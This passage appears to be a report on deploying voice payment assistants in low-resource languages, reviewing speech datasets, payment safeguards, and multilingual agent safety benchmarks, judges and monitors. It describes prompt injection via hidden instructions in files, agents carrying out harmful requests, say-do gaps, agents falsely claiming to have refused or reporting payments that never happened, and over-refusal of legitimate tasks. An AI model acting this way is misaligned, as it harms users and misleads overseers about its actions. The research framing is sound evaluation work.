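A provider can train and test a recogniser on several public collections.

| Dataset | Type of speech | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| WAXAL | People describing pictures, 2,279 transcribed hours | 19 African languages, not including Yoruba |
| African Next Voices | Conversation, more than 9,000 hours | AfriVox-v2 uses 15 of its languages |
| FLEURS and Common Voice | Mostly read aloud | Many, including African and Indian languages |
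| Kathbath | Read aloud | 11 Indian languages |
| Vaani | People describing pictures | Many Indian languages, including tribal ones |
| Voice of India | Phone conversations, 536 hours | 15 Indian languages, with only part of the data open |

PazaBench also draws on Naija Voices, from Nigeria, and AfriVoices-KE, from Kenya. Microsoft's farming project has used 3,000 hours of speech from Kenyan partners and is expanding to six languages, including Kikuyu, Dholuo and Somali. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for 44 tribal and regional Indian languages and dialects that none of the three comparison systems supports.

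Both the type of speech and the number of hours matter. In WaxalNet, fine-tuning one model on recordings of people describing pictures raised its error rate on read speech from 36.7% to 42.0%. Speech about orders and payments is scarce in these collections. AfriVox-v2 has only 3.3 hours of speech about finance across all its languages, and an AI model chose the topic labels, often wrongly. A payment service will need to record traders placing orders.

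### Tests of voice agents

Researchers have tested voice agents in several Indian languages. There appears to be no published test of one in an African language.

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on more than 6,000 generated voice requests in English and six Indian languages. The agents had to write tool calls, including some for ordering food and making payments. The best system filled in arguments correctly 60.6% of the time in English and 39.2% in the Indian languages.

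Jain and colleagues then changed only the transcript. In the five Indian languages other than Hindi, the model Gemma 3 filled in single tool calls correctly 41% of the time with transcripts from Whisper, a general speech recogniser, 63% with transcripts from a recogniser built for Indian languages, and 80% with perfect transcripts. A provider with a weak voice agent may therefore gain more from replacing the recogniser than the language model. However, the models are now old, and the recordings had no background noise.

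Newer agents do better. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,500 simulated calls in which agents worked on customers' records for businesses such as a shop and a phone company. Task completion in Hindi was within 3.2 points of English. But systems that received typed text scored 17 to 41 points higher than voice agents, depending on the language. The typed and voice systems used different models, so speech may not account for the whole gap.

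Hindi isn't a good guide to Yoruba, because speech recognisers already handle Hindi very well. The callers were also simulated by a program that read the agent's replies as text, so a price garbled in speech could not mislead it. A separate check of 72,164 spoken replies found audible errors in numbers, dates or currency in about 1.5% of them. Such an error could mislead a user who cannot read the screen about what she is agreeing to.

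A voice agent's timing needs a separate test. *IndicFDB* (2026) covers pauses, turn-taking and interruptions in ten languages spoken in India. If Amina says "ten pieces", stops to count her stock and then says "no, eight", an agent that mistakes the pause for the end of her request may order too many.

Until someone builds a Yoruba test, a provider could ask traders to record the tasks from its typed test. It would then give the assistant each task in three forms: the correct text, a recording made somewhere quiet, and the same recording with market noise added. Comparing the results would show how many failures come from speech recognition and how many more come from the noise.

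### Lost connections, repeated requests and stale data

These tests vary the speech but not the connection. The safeguards below come from ordinary payment software, not from research on agents, and they work in any language. They matter most for assistants that act on a user's behalf, because a trader who pays twice may not get her money back, while a farmer who receives the same advice twice only uses a little extra mobile data.

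**A lost connection** causes different problems depending on which link fails. If Amina's phone goes offline after she confirms an order, the server can complete the order and notify her later. If the server loses contact with the payment company after requesting a payment, it can't determine whether the payment went through. It should mark the payment as pending and check the company's records before retrying or notifying Amina.

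**A repeated request** can follow a lost reply. Suppose one payment in 50 goes through but the reply is lost, and the software always tries again. A trader who pays one supplier a week would make about one duplicate payment a year. To prevent this, the application creates a unique request number when Amina confirms the payment, and the payment company stores that number with the result. If the same number arrives again, the company returns the stored result without sending the money again.

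The application has to create the number, because a language model that retries might write a new tool call with a new number, and the company would treat it as a new payment. The number won't prevent a duplicate payment if Amina hears nothing, records her voice note again and confirms a second time. In that case, the application should look for a recent payment of the same amount to the same person and ask whether she wants another, rather than block the payment, since she may have sold out and want ten more pieces.

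**Stale data** is information that was correct when the phone or server saved it but no longer is. While an order waits for a connection, the price can rise, or someone else can spend from the account and make an overdraft more likely. Just before paying, the server should compare the current price, stock, balance and recipient's account with what Amina approved, and stop if a difference affects the order. Waiting orders should also expire. A correction such as "make it eight" may arrive after the order it was meant to change. If the phone numbers its messages, the server can spot a missing one and wait for it.

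### Shared phones

*Voice Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can understand a request, write a valid tool call and still act for the wrong speaker. On a shared phone, Amina's son could ask the assistant to repeat her last payment, or hear it read out a customer's message. Memory makes this worse if the assistant stores what it learns under the phone number, as if everyone who uses the phone were one person.

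Each person should have a separate profile and PIN, and the assistant should store what it remembers about each person separately. It should ask for the PIN before every payment and before it reads out a balance or private message. Voice recognition could give an extra warning that someone else is speaking, but a recording might fool it and a bad cold might lock Amina out. Separate profiles can't hide a conversation inside WhatsApp, where anyone holding the unlocked phone can scroll up and read it, so an assistant that runs there should keep sensitive details out of the chat.

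Other people's speech can also trigger an action by accident. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) describes a test in which people talk to themselves or to someone else, or a new speaker takes over, and the right response may be to do nothing. The tester has to check the records as well as listen, because a silent agent could still be carrying out a task.

A developer can test for all of these failures with a practice account:

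| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cuts the connection before and after each step of an order | The supplier receives one payment or none, and the assistant reports which |
| Sends the same confirmed request five times at once | One payment |
| Records the same order again after hearing no reply | The assistant mentions the earlier payment and asks before sending another |
| Places two identical orders and confirms that both are wanted | Two payments |
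| Changes the price or the supplier's account while an order is waiting | The assistant asks for approval again |
| Delays a correction until after the original order arrives | The assistant waits for the correction or asks, and sends no money for the old order |
| Hands the phone to someone else just after a payment | The new person can't make a payment or hear private messages without the PIN |
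| Plays a nearby trader saying "send him twenty thousand" | No payment, and no change in the account |

Most of these tests work with typed requests, so a small team can run them after every software update. The last one needs real recordings, preferably from a market where several people are talking at once.

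## Whether safe behaviour carries over between languages

An assistant can hear Amina and fill in every argument correctly, and still do something it should have refused or checked first. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and be wary of suspicious text, but they do this mostly in English, and the training may not carry over to Yoruba.

There are three risks. Someone may ask an agent to do harm, for example by messaging a trader's customers while posing as her bank. An attacker may hide an instruction in something the agent reads for a user, such as a price list with a line telling it to send money to a new account. Researchers call this prompt injection. Or a user may leave a necessary detail out of an innocent request. If Amina says "send Tunde the order" and has two contacts called Tunde, an agent that doesn't check which one she means could send a customer's name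 and address to the wrong man.

Amina is unlikely to ask for help with a crime, so hidden instructions and vague requests are the main risks she faces as a user. Other people's harmful requests still matter to her, because scammers would use agents to write to people like her.

### The joint exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of all three risks in nine languages. Government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part with the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

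The teams took most of their tasks from existing English tests, and the Kenyan team wrote ten new ones about fraud. They then translated the 156 tasks and the simulated tools the agents needed into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some teams also adapted local details. In the Hindi version, for example, Airtel Money replaced the Kenyan mobile-money service M-Pesa. The agents acted by calling tools, but no real money or data moved.

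In the Kiswahili set, 93 of the 156 tasks were harmful requests, 38 contained a hidden instruction, and 25 were vague or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed. An agent passed a harmful request only by refusing outright, so starting and then stopping counted as a failure. With a hidden instruction, it had to ignore the instruction without refusing the user's own task. On a vague request, it had to finish safely or ask for clarification, and it failed if it couldn't work the tools. The overall pass rate therefore measures both caution and skill with the tools, and about three-fifths of the tasks behind it are harmful requests that few ordinary users make.

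Human annotators decided what counted as a pass. Model A, a large closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B, a smaller open model, passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of about 23%. The testing bodies did not name either model.

In each cell below, the first figure is for Model A and the second for Model B. The English figures come from the Japanese team's count.

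| Language | Harmful requests | Hidden instructions | Vague or risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49%, 33% | 66%, 8% | 68%, 28% |
| Hindi | 41%, 31% | 61%, 11% | 56%, 32% |
| Kiswahili | 33%, 13% | 79%, 32% | 72%, 28% |
| Telugu | 22%, 19% | 53%, 5% | Not reported |

Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. In Kiswahili, both models did much worse than in English on harmful requests but better on hidden instructions. In Telugu, they did worse on both. Model A had its best overall score in English, while Model B passed 35% of tasks in French and only 24% in English. The choice of model mattered about as much as the language, since Model A beat Model B in every language, by 23 points on average.

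Many of these differences are too small to rely on. With 38 tasks and one attempt at each, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so Model A's better score on hidden instructions in Kiswahili may be due to chance. The Telugu result on harmful requests is less likely to be, since Model A refused about 46 of the 93 requests in English and about 20 in Telugu.

The exercise had other weaknesses. Some names in the translated tasks no longer matched those in the tools, which made the tools fail. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and one produced false personal data while advising the user to treat such simulations responsibly. Annotators disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The agents were often incompetent, failing about 30% of the harmless tasks even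 in English. The tests date from 2025, and newer models could do much better.

A comparison with an earlier exercise suggests that models are harder to make safe as agents than in conversation. The same network of testing bodies had tested models in conversation, and pass rates reached about 99%. Even the weakest category scored higher than the best results in the agent exercise. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the size of the gap means little, but it is plausible that pass rates are lower for agents.

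### Agents that obey harmful requests

One of the Kenyan tasks involved a mobile-money scam. Both models refused it in English and carried it out in Telugu. A single task can't show how often this happens, but a larger test gives a better idea.

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) ran 194,400 trials with 30 models in five languages. They wrote 108 harmful workplace requests in Portuguese, such as excluding women from a job shortlist, and used an AI model to translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. They ran each request in six versions, five of which added social pressure, and under two sets of standing instructions like those a company gives its agent. The agents had 21 ordinary office tools, and an AI judge decided whether they had used them to do the harm, whatever they said in their replies.

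Bonás and colleagues found that 2.76% of trials ended in a harmful action when the agent's standing instructions included a rule to refuse unethical requests. Without that rule, the figure rose to 13.64%. Social pressure raised or lowered the rate by less than three percentage points. The instructions were in the language of the request and only a few lines long, so a provider could add something similar in Yoruba with very little effort.

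To isolate the effect of language, Bonás and colleagues compared each model's behaviour in English with its behaviour in other languages. When given the ethical instructions, 14 of the 30 models did more harm in Hindi than in English, four did less, and 12 did the same. The result for Portuguese was nearly the same, and bad translation can't explain it because the team wrote the requests in Portuguese. The team found no clear difference between English and either Spanish or Mandarin. Without the ethical instructions, models did more harm in Spanish and Hindi than in English, but the Hindi result became statistically uncertain when the team left out six scenarios with incomplete data.

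Results varied widely between models. With the ethical instructions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, acted on 1.23% of harmful requests in English and 40.22% in Hindi. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in any of the five languages, with or without the instructions. As a group, the nine cheapest models acted on 0.81% of harmful requests in English and 8.43% in Hindi, while the six most expensive stayed below 0.1% in both.

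That is a problem for services that have to choose a cheap model, though price is only a rough guide to safety. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B costs less than a tenth as much as the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 and did harm less than half as often.

Awkward wording may account for some of the gap in Hindi, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests and no bilingual reviewer checked them systematically. One Portuguese speaker checked the judge's verdicts on 83 Portuguese responses, but nobody did the same for Hindi. Some of the researchers work at Maritaca AI, which makes two of the models tested. None of the five languages in the test is low-resource.

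Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, provide evidence on languages closer to Amina's. They tested ten models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each of the 296 harmful requests included a web address, which the agent could open or ignore. If it opened the page, it then wrote an answer. The agents' only action is fetching a page, and any harm comes from the advice they write afterwards.

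On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. All ten models had a higher average in the other languages. Opening a page does no harm by itself, so the share of requests that end in a harmful answer matters more. The table estimates this share by multiplying how often each model opened the page by how often it then gave a harmful answer, and averaging the results within each group.

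| Models | English | Hindi | Swahili | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 39% | 46% | 48% | 47% |
| Two larger open models | 19% | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| Four closed models | 18% | 28% | 37% | 55% |

The closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did the least harm in English and the most in Igbo. One likely reason is that they know enough Igbo to give a useful answer, while the small models often don't. The closed models were also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. They opened pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, but for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo.

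These closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. AI models also did the translation. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check of meaning, the increase in opened pages fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points, so translation errors explain little of the increase. The harm ratings are less certain because native speakers checked them only in English, Chinese and Hindi.

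### When the reply and the action disagree

A tester who reads only an agent's replies will miss some of the harm, because an agent can refuse or object in its text while carrying out the harmful request through a tool call. This is called a say-do gap. In one of Bonás and colleagues' trials, the model Qwen3-14B made a payment to bribe an inspector, then warned the user that bribery is illegal and recommended legal alternatives.

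Such gaps appeared in 1,441 trials, or 8.57% of the 16,822 trials in which an agent made a tool call with real content that could change something. This is less than 1% of all trials, because most models usually refused and made no call. More than half of the gaps came from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and a few Qwen models, while several of the stronger models had none.

When an agent refused or objected in its text but still made the tool call, the text was almost no sign that the call was harmless. Bonás and colleagues replayed the stored tool calls in a simulated company, and 69% of the calls with a refusal or objection changed the company's records, compared with 74% of those where the agent complied without objecting.

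The exact rate is uncertain. Correcting for the judge's mistakes on the Portuguese sample raises the estimate from 8.57% to 12.9%, with a plausible range of 5% to 24%. The differences between languages are even less certain. The rate was 16% in Mandarin and 3% in Spanish, but one model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced four-fifths of the Mandarin cases under the ethical instructions.

The Korean team in the joint exercise also saw some agents warn against a task and then do it, and others begin a harmful action and then tell the user they had refused. Falsely claiming to have refused is especially dangerous for users who can't easily check the records, because they have no reason to look. This is another reason to base the assistant's final message on the payment provider's record.

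### Instructions hidden in pages and files

MAPS, the suite in which Hofman and colleagues translated users' requests into 11 languages, includes 400 security tasks. In these tasks, agents use simulated tools while an attacker tries to misdirect them, sometimes by injecting text. When the agents ran on GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. The gap was smaller, at 8.8 points, for Qwen-2, an older model.

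Translating the user's request into English before passing it to the agent lowered the attack success rate to 40.4%, closing about half of the gap. Letting the agent decide whether to translate helped less, at 43.3%. As with faulty tool calls, this remedy needs a translator that handles the language well, and it does not stop attacks that already work in English.

In the joint exercise, however, both models did better in Farsi than in English on tasks where the user meant no harm, including those with a hidden instruction. The Canadian team, which ran the Farsi tests, doubts that this was caution. The agents often failed to operate the translated tools, and they sometimes left harmful actions half done in Farsi that they completed in English. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

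The design of the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. The joint exercise used translated instructions, which an agent with weak Farsi could fail to follow. Hofman and colleagues say they preserved the attack text exactly, but elsewhere they describe translated attacks, so it isn't clear how much of the text stayed in English. The attacks in the joint exercise were also fairly crude, and a real attacker would probably put in more effort. Agents often treated the hidden instruction as ordinary text and ignored it.

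If the agent could pay only Amina's saved suppliers, an instruction hidden in a price list couldn't make it send her money to a stranger, whatever language the instruction was in. That limit wouldn't protect her customers' addresses, so the agent should also have no access to customer records while it reads a supplier's file.

### Innocent requests that go wrong

In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, which describes a test without attackers. They gave three unnamed models 12 everyday tasks, such as handling a refund, welcoming a new employee and booking a flight. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model. They scored separately whether the agent did the job and whether it kept private information private. They did not compare languages,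 so the results show how common these mistakes are before accounting for any effect of language.

Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the group of tasks and the institute. Most of the others came close. Agents met 74% to 94% of the individual task requirements and 80% to 100% of the safety requirements, but a single mistake can expose a password. In Singapore's version of a delivery enquiry, a customer pressed the agent for details about the shop's supplier. Two of the models met every task requirement in every run but also broke at least one safety rule each time.

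The agents' reports were also unreliable. One agent told a customer that the shop had flagged her as a risk, then recorded that it had kept this from her. Another clicked "Pay" on a flight-booking site and reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared on the page. It then added both flights to a calendar as confirmed. If Amina's assistant did this, her supplier would hold back the cloth and she would not know why.

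Even a careful test gives only a rough estimate. On the same six tasks, one model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version of the test and 35.0% in Korea's. A gap that large between two languages could easily come from differences in how two teams built their tests.

The joint exercise offers a little evidence on how language affects the handling of innocent requests. Model A handled vague requests about as well in Kiswahili as in English, though with 25 tasks the margin of error is about 20 points. In Telugu, about 14% of Model A's tasks on sensitive information failed for technical reasons, compared with 1.3% in English. The Korean team noticed, but didn't count, that agents more often asked a clarifying question in English and went straight ahead in Korean. Going ahead without asking would be a problem when an assistant has to choose between two people named Tunde.

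### Refusing legitimate requests

An agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on tests of harmful requests, but it would be useless to Amina, who can lose a sale if the agent refuses at the wrong moment. Excessive refusal could easily be worse in languages where a model has trouble telling an ordinary payment from a suspicious one.

Bonás and colleagues checked for this by pairing 11 of their harmful requests with legitimate ones that used the same tools, such as paying an authorised invoice. Models completed 82.8% of the legitimate requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate trials and did no harm in the matching harmful ones, so an agent can do both. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did no harm but completed only 61 of 110 legitimate trials. The other 49 may include wrong tool calls and requests for clarification as well as refusals.

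Across all models, about one in six apparently safe results came from a model that had failed the matching legitimate task. Those results are weak evidence of good judgement, since the model may have been unable to carry out the harmful task.

Nawal and colleagues found the same problem when they sorted the harmless answers of four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% cited language difficulties or were unusable. A user with a legitimate question would probably get these unhelpful replies too.

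Models that only answer questions are inconsistent too. *IndicSafe*, a safety test in Indian languages, found 12.8% agreement across languages. That figure doesn't show which language is safer, because the inconsistency can come from refusing harmless requests as well as from allowing harmful ones.

A filter in front of the agent involves the same trade-off. The Canadian team ran a small safety model, Granite Guardian, on the Telugu prompts, and it flagged 99% of those about fraud and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. The team doesn't report how many legitimate requests it would have blocked. Before using such a filter, a provider should measure this on ordinary Yoruba requests that might look suspicious, such as placing a large order with a new supplier or sending a customer's address to a courier.

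### Are low-resource languages always less safe?

The belief that safety gets worse as a language's resources shrink comes largely from chat models. Bonás and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Deng and colleagues in which 0.63% of ChatGPT's responses were unsafe in English and 28.25% in Bengali. For agents the picture is more complicated, because an agent has to be both willing and able to do harm:

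chance of harm = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds when it tries

When a model is weak in a language, it can be more likely to attempt a harmful request and less likely to complete it. Suppose an agent attempts 5% of harmful requests in English and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, while in Yoruba it attempts 15% and succeeds in 30%. It completes 4.5% of harmful requests in both languages, so a test that counted only completed harm would show no difference. If a new model still attempts 15% in Yoruba but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, the rate of completed harm there triples to 13.5%.

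The evidence that agents are more willing to attempt harm in low-resource languages is fairly strong. All ten models tested by Nawal and colleagues opened more pages on average for harmful requests outside English, with the largest increases mostly in the lower-resource languages. The evidence on completed harm is much more mixed, as the Farsi and Kiswahili results show. The amount of digital text in a language also doesn't predict well how much harm models do in it. In *Lumen-bench*, models did more harm in Portuguese than in English but not clearly more in Mandarin, although both languages have a lot of text online.

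Three models did no harm in *Lumen-bench*, so a gap in safety between languages isn't inevitable, at least among widely used languages. None of these agent tests includes Yoruba, and the results for Igbo and Swahili come from older models.

A provider that tests its assistant in Yoruba should count attempted harm as well as completed harm, and check that the assistant can do legitimate tasks with the same tools. It should repeat the test whenever it switches to a model that is better at Yoruba, because the old model may have avoided some harm only because it failed at the task.

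## Whether machines can grade and monitor agents in these languages

Counting attempted harm in Yoruba requires reading what the agent wrote and did in every test run. Before release, developers leave much of this reading to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output or trajectory. After release, an automatic monitor does similar work, flagging or stopping activity that looks wrong.

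Native-speaking reviewers are too few and too expensive to do either job alone. For *TukaBench*, a safety test for African languages, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) paid native speakers $0.20 to label each chat reply, and three people labelled each reply that was checked by hand. At that price, reading 20,000 conversations once would cost $4,000. An agent's trajectory usually takes longer to read than a chat reply, and the reader has to understand the task, such as making a payment, as well as the language.

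The evidence for LLM judges comes mostly from English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an early study in which the strongest models agreed with people more than 80% of the time in English. Its survey of the main archive of language-technology research found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 that use them to assess output in several languages or a low-resource one. Many of the 33 relied on a single judge, and only one combined the verdicts of several. Most of the 33 used judges to grade translations, summaries and answers, so they are weak evidence about how well judges grade agents.

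### How judges did on agents' trajectories

The joint exercise by government testing bodies gives more direct evidence about agents that act, because two LLM judges and human annotators graded the same trajectories. One judge, a large closed model, disagreed with the annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language. The other, a smaller open model whose developer lists only English as a supported language, disagreed in 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues report the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. That ranking is uncertain, since the Australian team's figures for Mandarin range from 34% to 65%, depending on the judge and the topic.

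The two automated judges were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than people in Mandarin. They classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In some cases they passed agents that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as a failure. One judge recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent had started the task.

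The language of the task could also change the verdict. In one Kenyan task, the agent had to pose as a sales agent and talk a customer through a mobile payment code. The agents did so in both English and Telugu, but the smaller judge failed this behaviour in English and passed it in Telugu.

An overall score can hide such errors completely. The Japanese team's percentages for one agent in English convert to these numbers of passes:

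| Type of task | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden instructions | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Vague or risky requests | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| **Total** | **156** | **88** | **88** |

The totals are identical, yet the judge and the annotators must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks. The judge was too lenient about harmful requests and too strict about hidden instructions, and the two errors cancelled out. A developer should therefore compare verdicts task by task.

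A judge's accuracy also depends on which agent it is grading. On fraud tasks in Kiswahili, the larger judge's grades differed from human grades on 19.5% of the stronger agent's runs and 40.3% of the weaker agent's. The weaker agent often asked for more information instead of refusing or complying, which made its behaviour hard to classify. A judge checked on one model's output needs to be checked again if the provider switches to another.

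Under the original instructions, the judge had to decide whether each task was harmful before grading the agent, although the testers already knew. The French team tried simpler instructions that leave out this step. For Amina's payments, most of the grading needs no judge, because a program can compare the practice account with the expected result. A judge is more useful for questions such as whether the spoken summary was clear.

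### Bad replies that look like refusals

TukaBench tests chat replies, so its results apply more directly to assistants that give advice than to agents that take actions. Akinode and colleagues gave models harmful requests in English and seven African languages, and had GPT-4.1 sort the replies into refusals, harmful answers, and off-target replies. An off-target reply usually meant that the tested model had not understood the request.

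Across 16 models, the average refusal rate was 78% in English and 63% in six of the African languages. Most of the difference came from off-target replies, which rose from 6% to 20%, while harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. A judge with only two labels, "harmful" and "not harmful", would have shown almost no difference between the languages.

To check the judge, three native speakers labelled each of 1,500 replies from five models. The first three columns of figures below show the majority's labels, and the last two show how often a judge's label matched the majority's.

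| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Off target | GPT-4.1 agrees | Claude Opus 5 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% | 60.1% |

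Models gave harmful answers less often in Amharic than in Swahili, but this may not mean they are safer in Amharic. They refused only 15% of the harmful requests in Amharic, and a newer model that understands the language better might answer many of the rest.

Agreement between human reviewers and GPT-4.1 fell from 80% in Swahili to less than 60% in Igbo and Amharic. Akinode and colleagues suggest that Amharic's script makes it harder for models to process. Newer judges raised average agreement only slightly, from 65% with GPT-4.1 to 68% with Claude Opus 5 and 70% with Gemini 3.5, and both did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. Some of the disagreement probably reflects how hard the labels are to apply, since an evasive answer can look like a refusal to one reader and a misunderstanding to another. The human check included no English replies, so agreement in these languages can't be compared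 with agreement in English.

In *AfriGuard*, a later test of ten African languages, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) also found models failing to help with harmful requests because their replies were garbled or incomplete. They trained a small model to recognise refusals. It scored above 90 out of 100 in English and the African languages, while an existing detector with no African training data scored below 70. Some candidate judge models refused to grade harmful material because of their safety training. Testers should record those cases as ungraded, since counting them as safe would hide some of the worst replies.

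### What a judge's count means

In an invented example, a service has 1,000 conversations in English, of which 2% are harmful. Its judge flags 70% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Harmless | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **63** | **937** |

The judge flags 63 conversations, or 6.3% of the total, which is more than three times the true rate of harmful ones. Only 14 of those flags are correct, and the judge misses six of the 20 harmful conversations.

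If the provider knows the judge's error rates, it can work back to the true figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (share flagged + share of harmless cases cleared − 1) ÷ (share of harm caught + share of harmless cases cleared − 1)

Here that gives (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.013 ÷ 0.65, which is 2%.

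The formula gives a wrong estimate if the provider uses error rates from another language. Suppose the service has another 1,000 conversations in Yoruba, again with 20 harmful ones, but the judge catches only half of them. It flags those 10 and 49 harmless ones, or 5.9% of the total. With the English error rates, the formula gives 0.009 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.4%. Yoruba appears safer than English, though the only difference is that the judge misses more harmful conversations in Yoruba.

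A small rise in false alarms distorts the estimate even more. If the judge also clears 93% of harmless Yoruba conversations instead of 95%, it flags about 7.9% of all Yoruba conversations. If the provider adjusts that figure using the English error rates, it estimates that 4.4% are harmful, more than twice the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge catches 55% of harmful cases and clears 50% of harmless ones, the correction divides by only 0.05, so a one-point error in the share flagged changes the corrected estimate by 20 points.

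The error rates have to come from conversations that people have labelled. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled cases narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, assuming unlimited machine-graded cases. That is precise enough for a test that agents often fail, but not for measuring harm that occurs in 2% of conversations.

When harm is rare, having native speakers read a random sample of conversations can give a more precise estimate than correcting the judge's. Suppose native speakers label 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations to measure the judge's errors. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a corrected estimate of 2% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, however many conversations the judge then graded. If the same people instead read 1,000 conversations chosen at random, and made no mistakes, the margin would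 be about 0.9 points. The judge is still useful for finding harmful conversations, but the provider should estimate how common they are from the random sample.

### Safety filters in low-resource languages

A safety filter is a model that labels a message as safe or unsafe, often before the agent acts on it. Filters are usually smaller and cheaper to run than judges, so a provider can run one on every message.

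Most of the material for building and testing safety filters is in languages with plenty of text. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that almost 90% of the datasets it examined included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, while fewer than 8% included any of the least-resourced. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test in African languages, found that every family of filters scored highest in English, where the best filter reached 98.56 out of 100. It calls English scores "a deceptive ceiling".

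AfriGuard, the most detailed source, has about 1,000 test requests in each of ten African languages, including Yoruba. Each local scenario comes with two harmless and two harmful requests, so a filter can't succeed by reacting to the topic alone. Nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1% or less on a measure that combines missed harm with false alarms, where random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used filters, mostly missed harm, while the others tended to flag harmless requests.

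General-purpose models did much better. The best open one, a 9-billion-parameter model with extra training on African languages, scored 90.6%. Azime and colleagues also trained a filter with only 270 million parameters that was competitive with models up to 30 times its size. A provider could run a filter that small on its own server instead of sending customers' messages to another company for checking. But the filter's training data came from the same process as the test, in which an AI model wrote the requests and people reviewed the translations, and real traders' messages would be messier.

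*IndicGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter filter that covers ten South Asian languages and outperformed an earlier multilingual filter. Its developers also tested it on six languages it had not been trained on, including Dogri and Konkani. This is a sensible test for any provider whose customers speak languages that lack training data but are related to those the filter was trained on.

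The small filter that flagged 96.5% of the joint exercise's Telugu prompts about sensitive information may have been far too strict. Of the 79 prompts in that category, 50 came from users who meant no harm. If the Canadian team ran the filter on all 79, it flagged at least 47 innocent requests. A service that blocked every flagged message would then have been almost unusable.

These tests all concern messages, so they are more relevant to assistants that advise than to those that act. Nothing in the sentence "pay Tunde 600,000 naira" would cause a filter to flag it, even if Amina owes him only 60,000.

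### Watching words and watching actions

A monitor can also examine an agent's tool calls. A payment of ₦600,000 looks the same whether the customer asked for it in Yoruba, Hindi or English. Checking these calls also catches cases where the agent says one thing and does another.

The steps an agent takes to make a payment can vary with the language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) compared the steps that eight models took on the same tasks in 41 languages, across 2.38 million runs. The models could call tools such as translation, search and a calculator, but the calls were not executed, and most of the tasks came from language tests such as reading comprehension. The study therefore covers how agents plan their actions and includes no real transactions.

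A model may take different steps even when it gets the same task twice in one language. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran everything twice and calculated:

share of behaviour kept = agreement between languages ÷ agreement between two runs in the same language

With the models' deliberate randomness switched off, two runs of Llama 4 Maverick in the same language scored 0.90 for agreement, where 1 means identical steps. Runs in different languages scored 0.64, about 71% of the same-language score. For three other large models, with different designs and training, the figure was between 71% and 73%.

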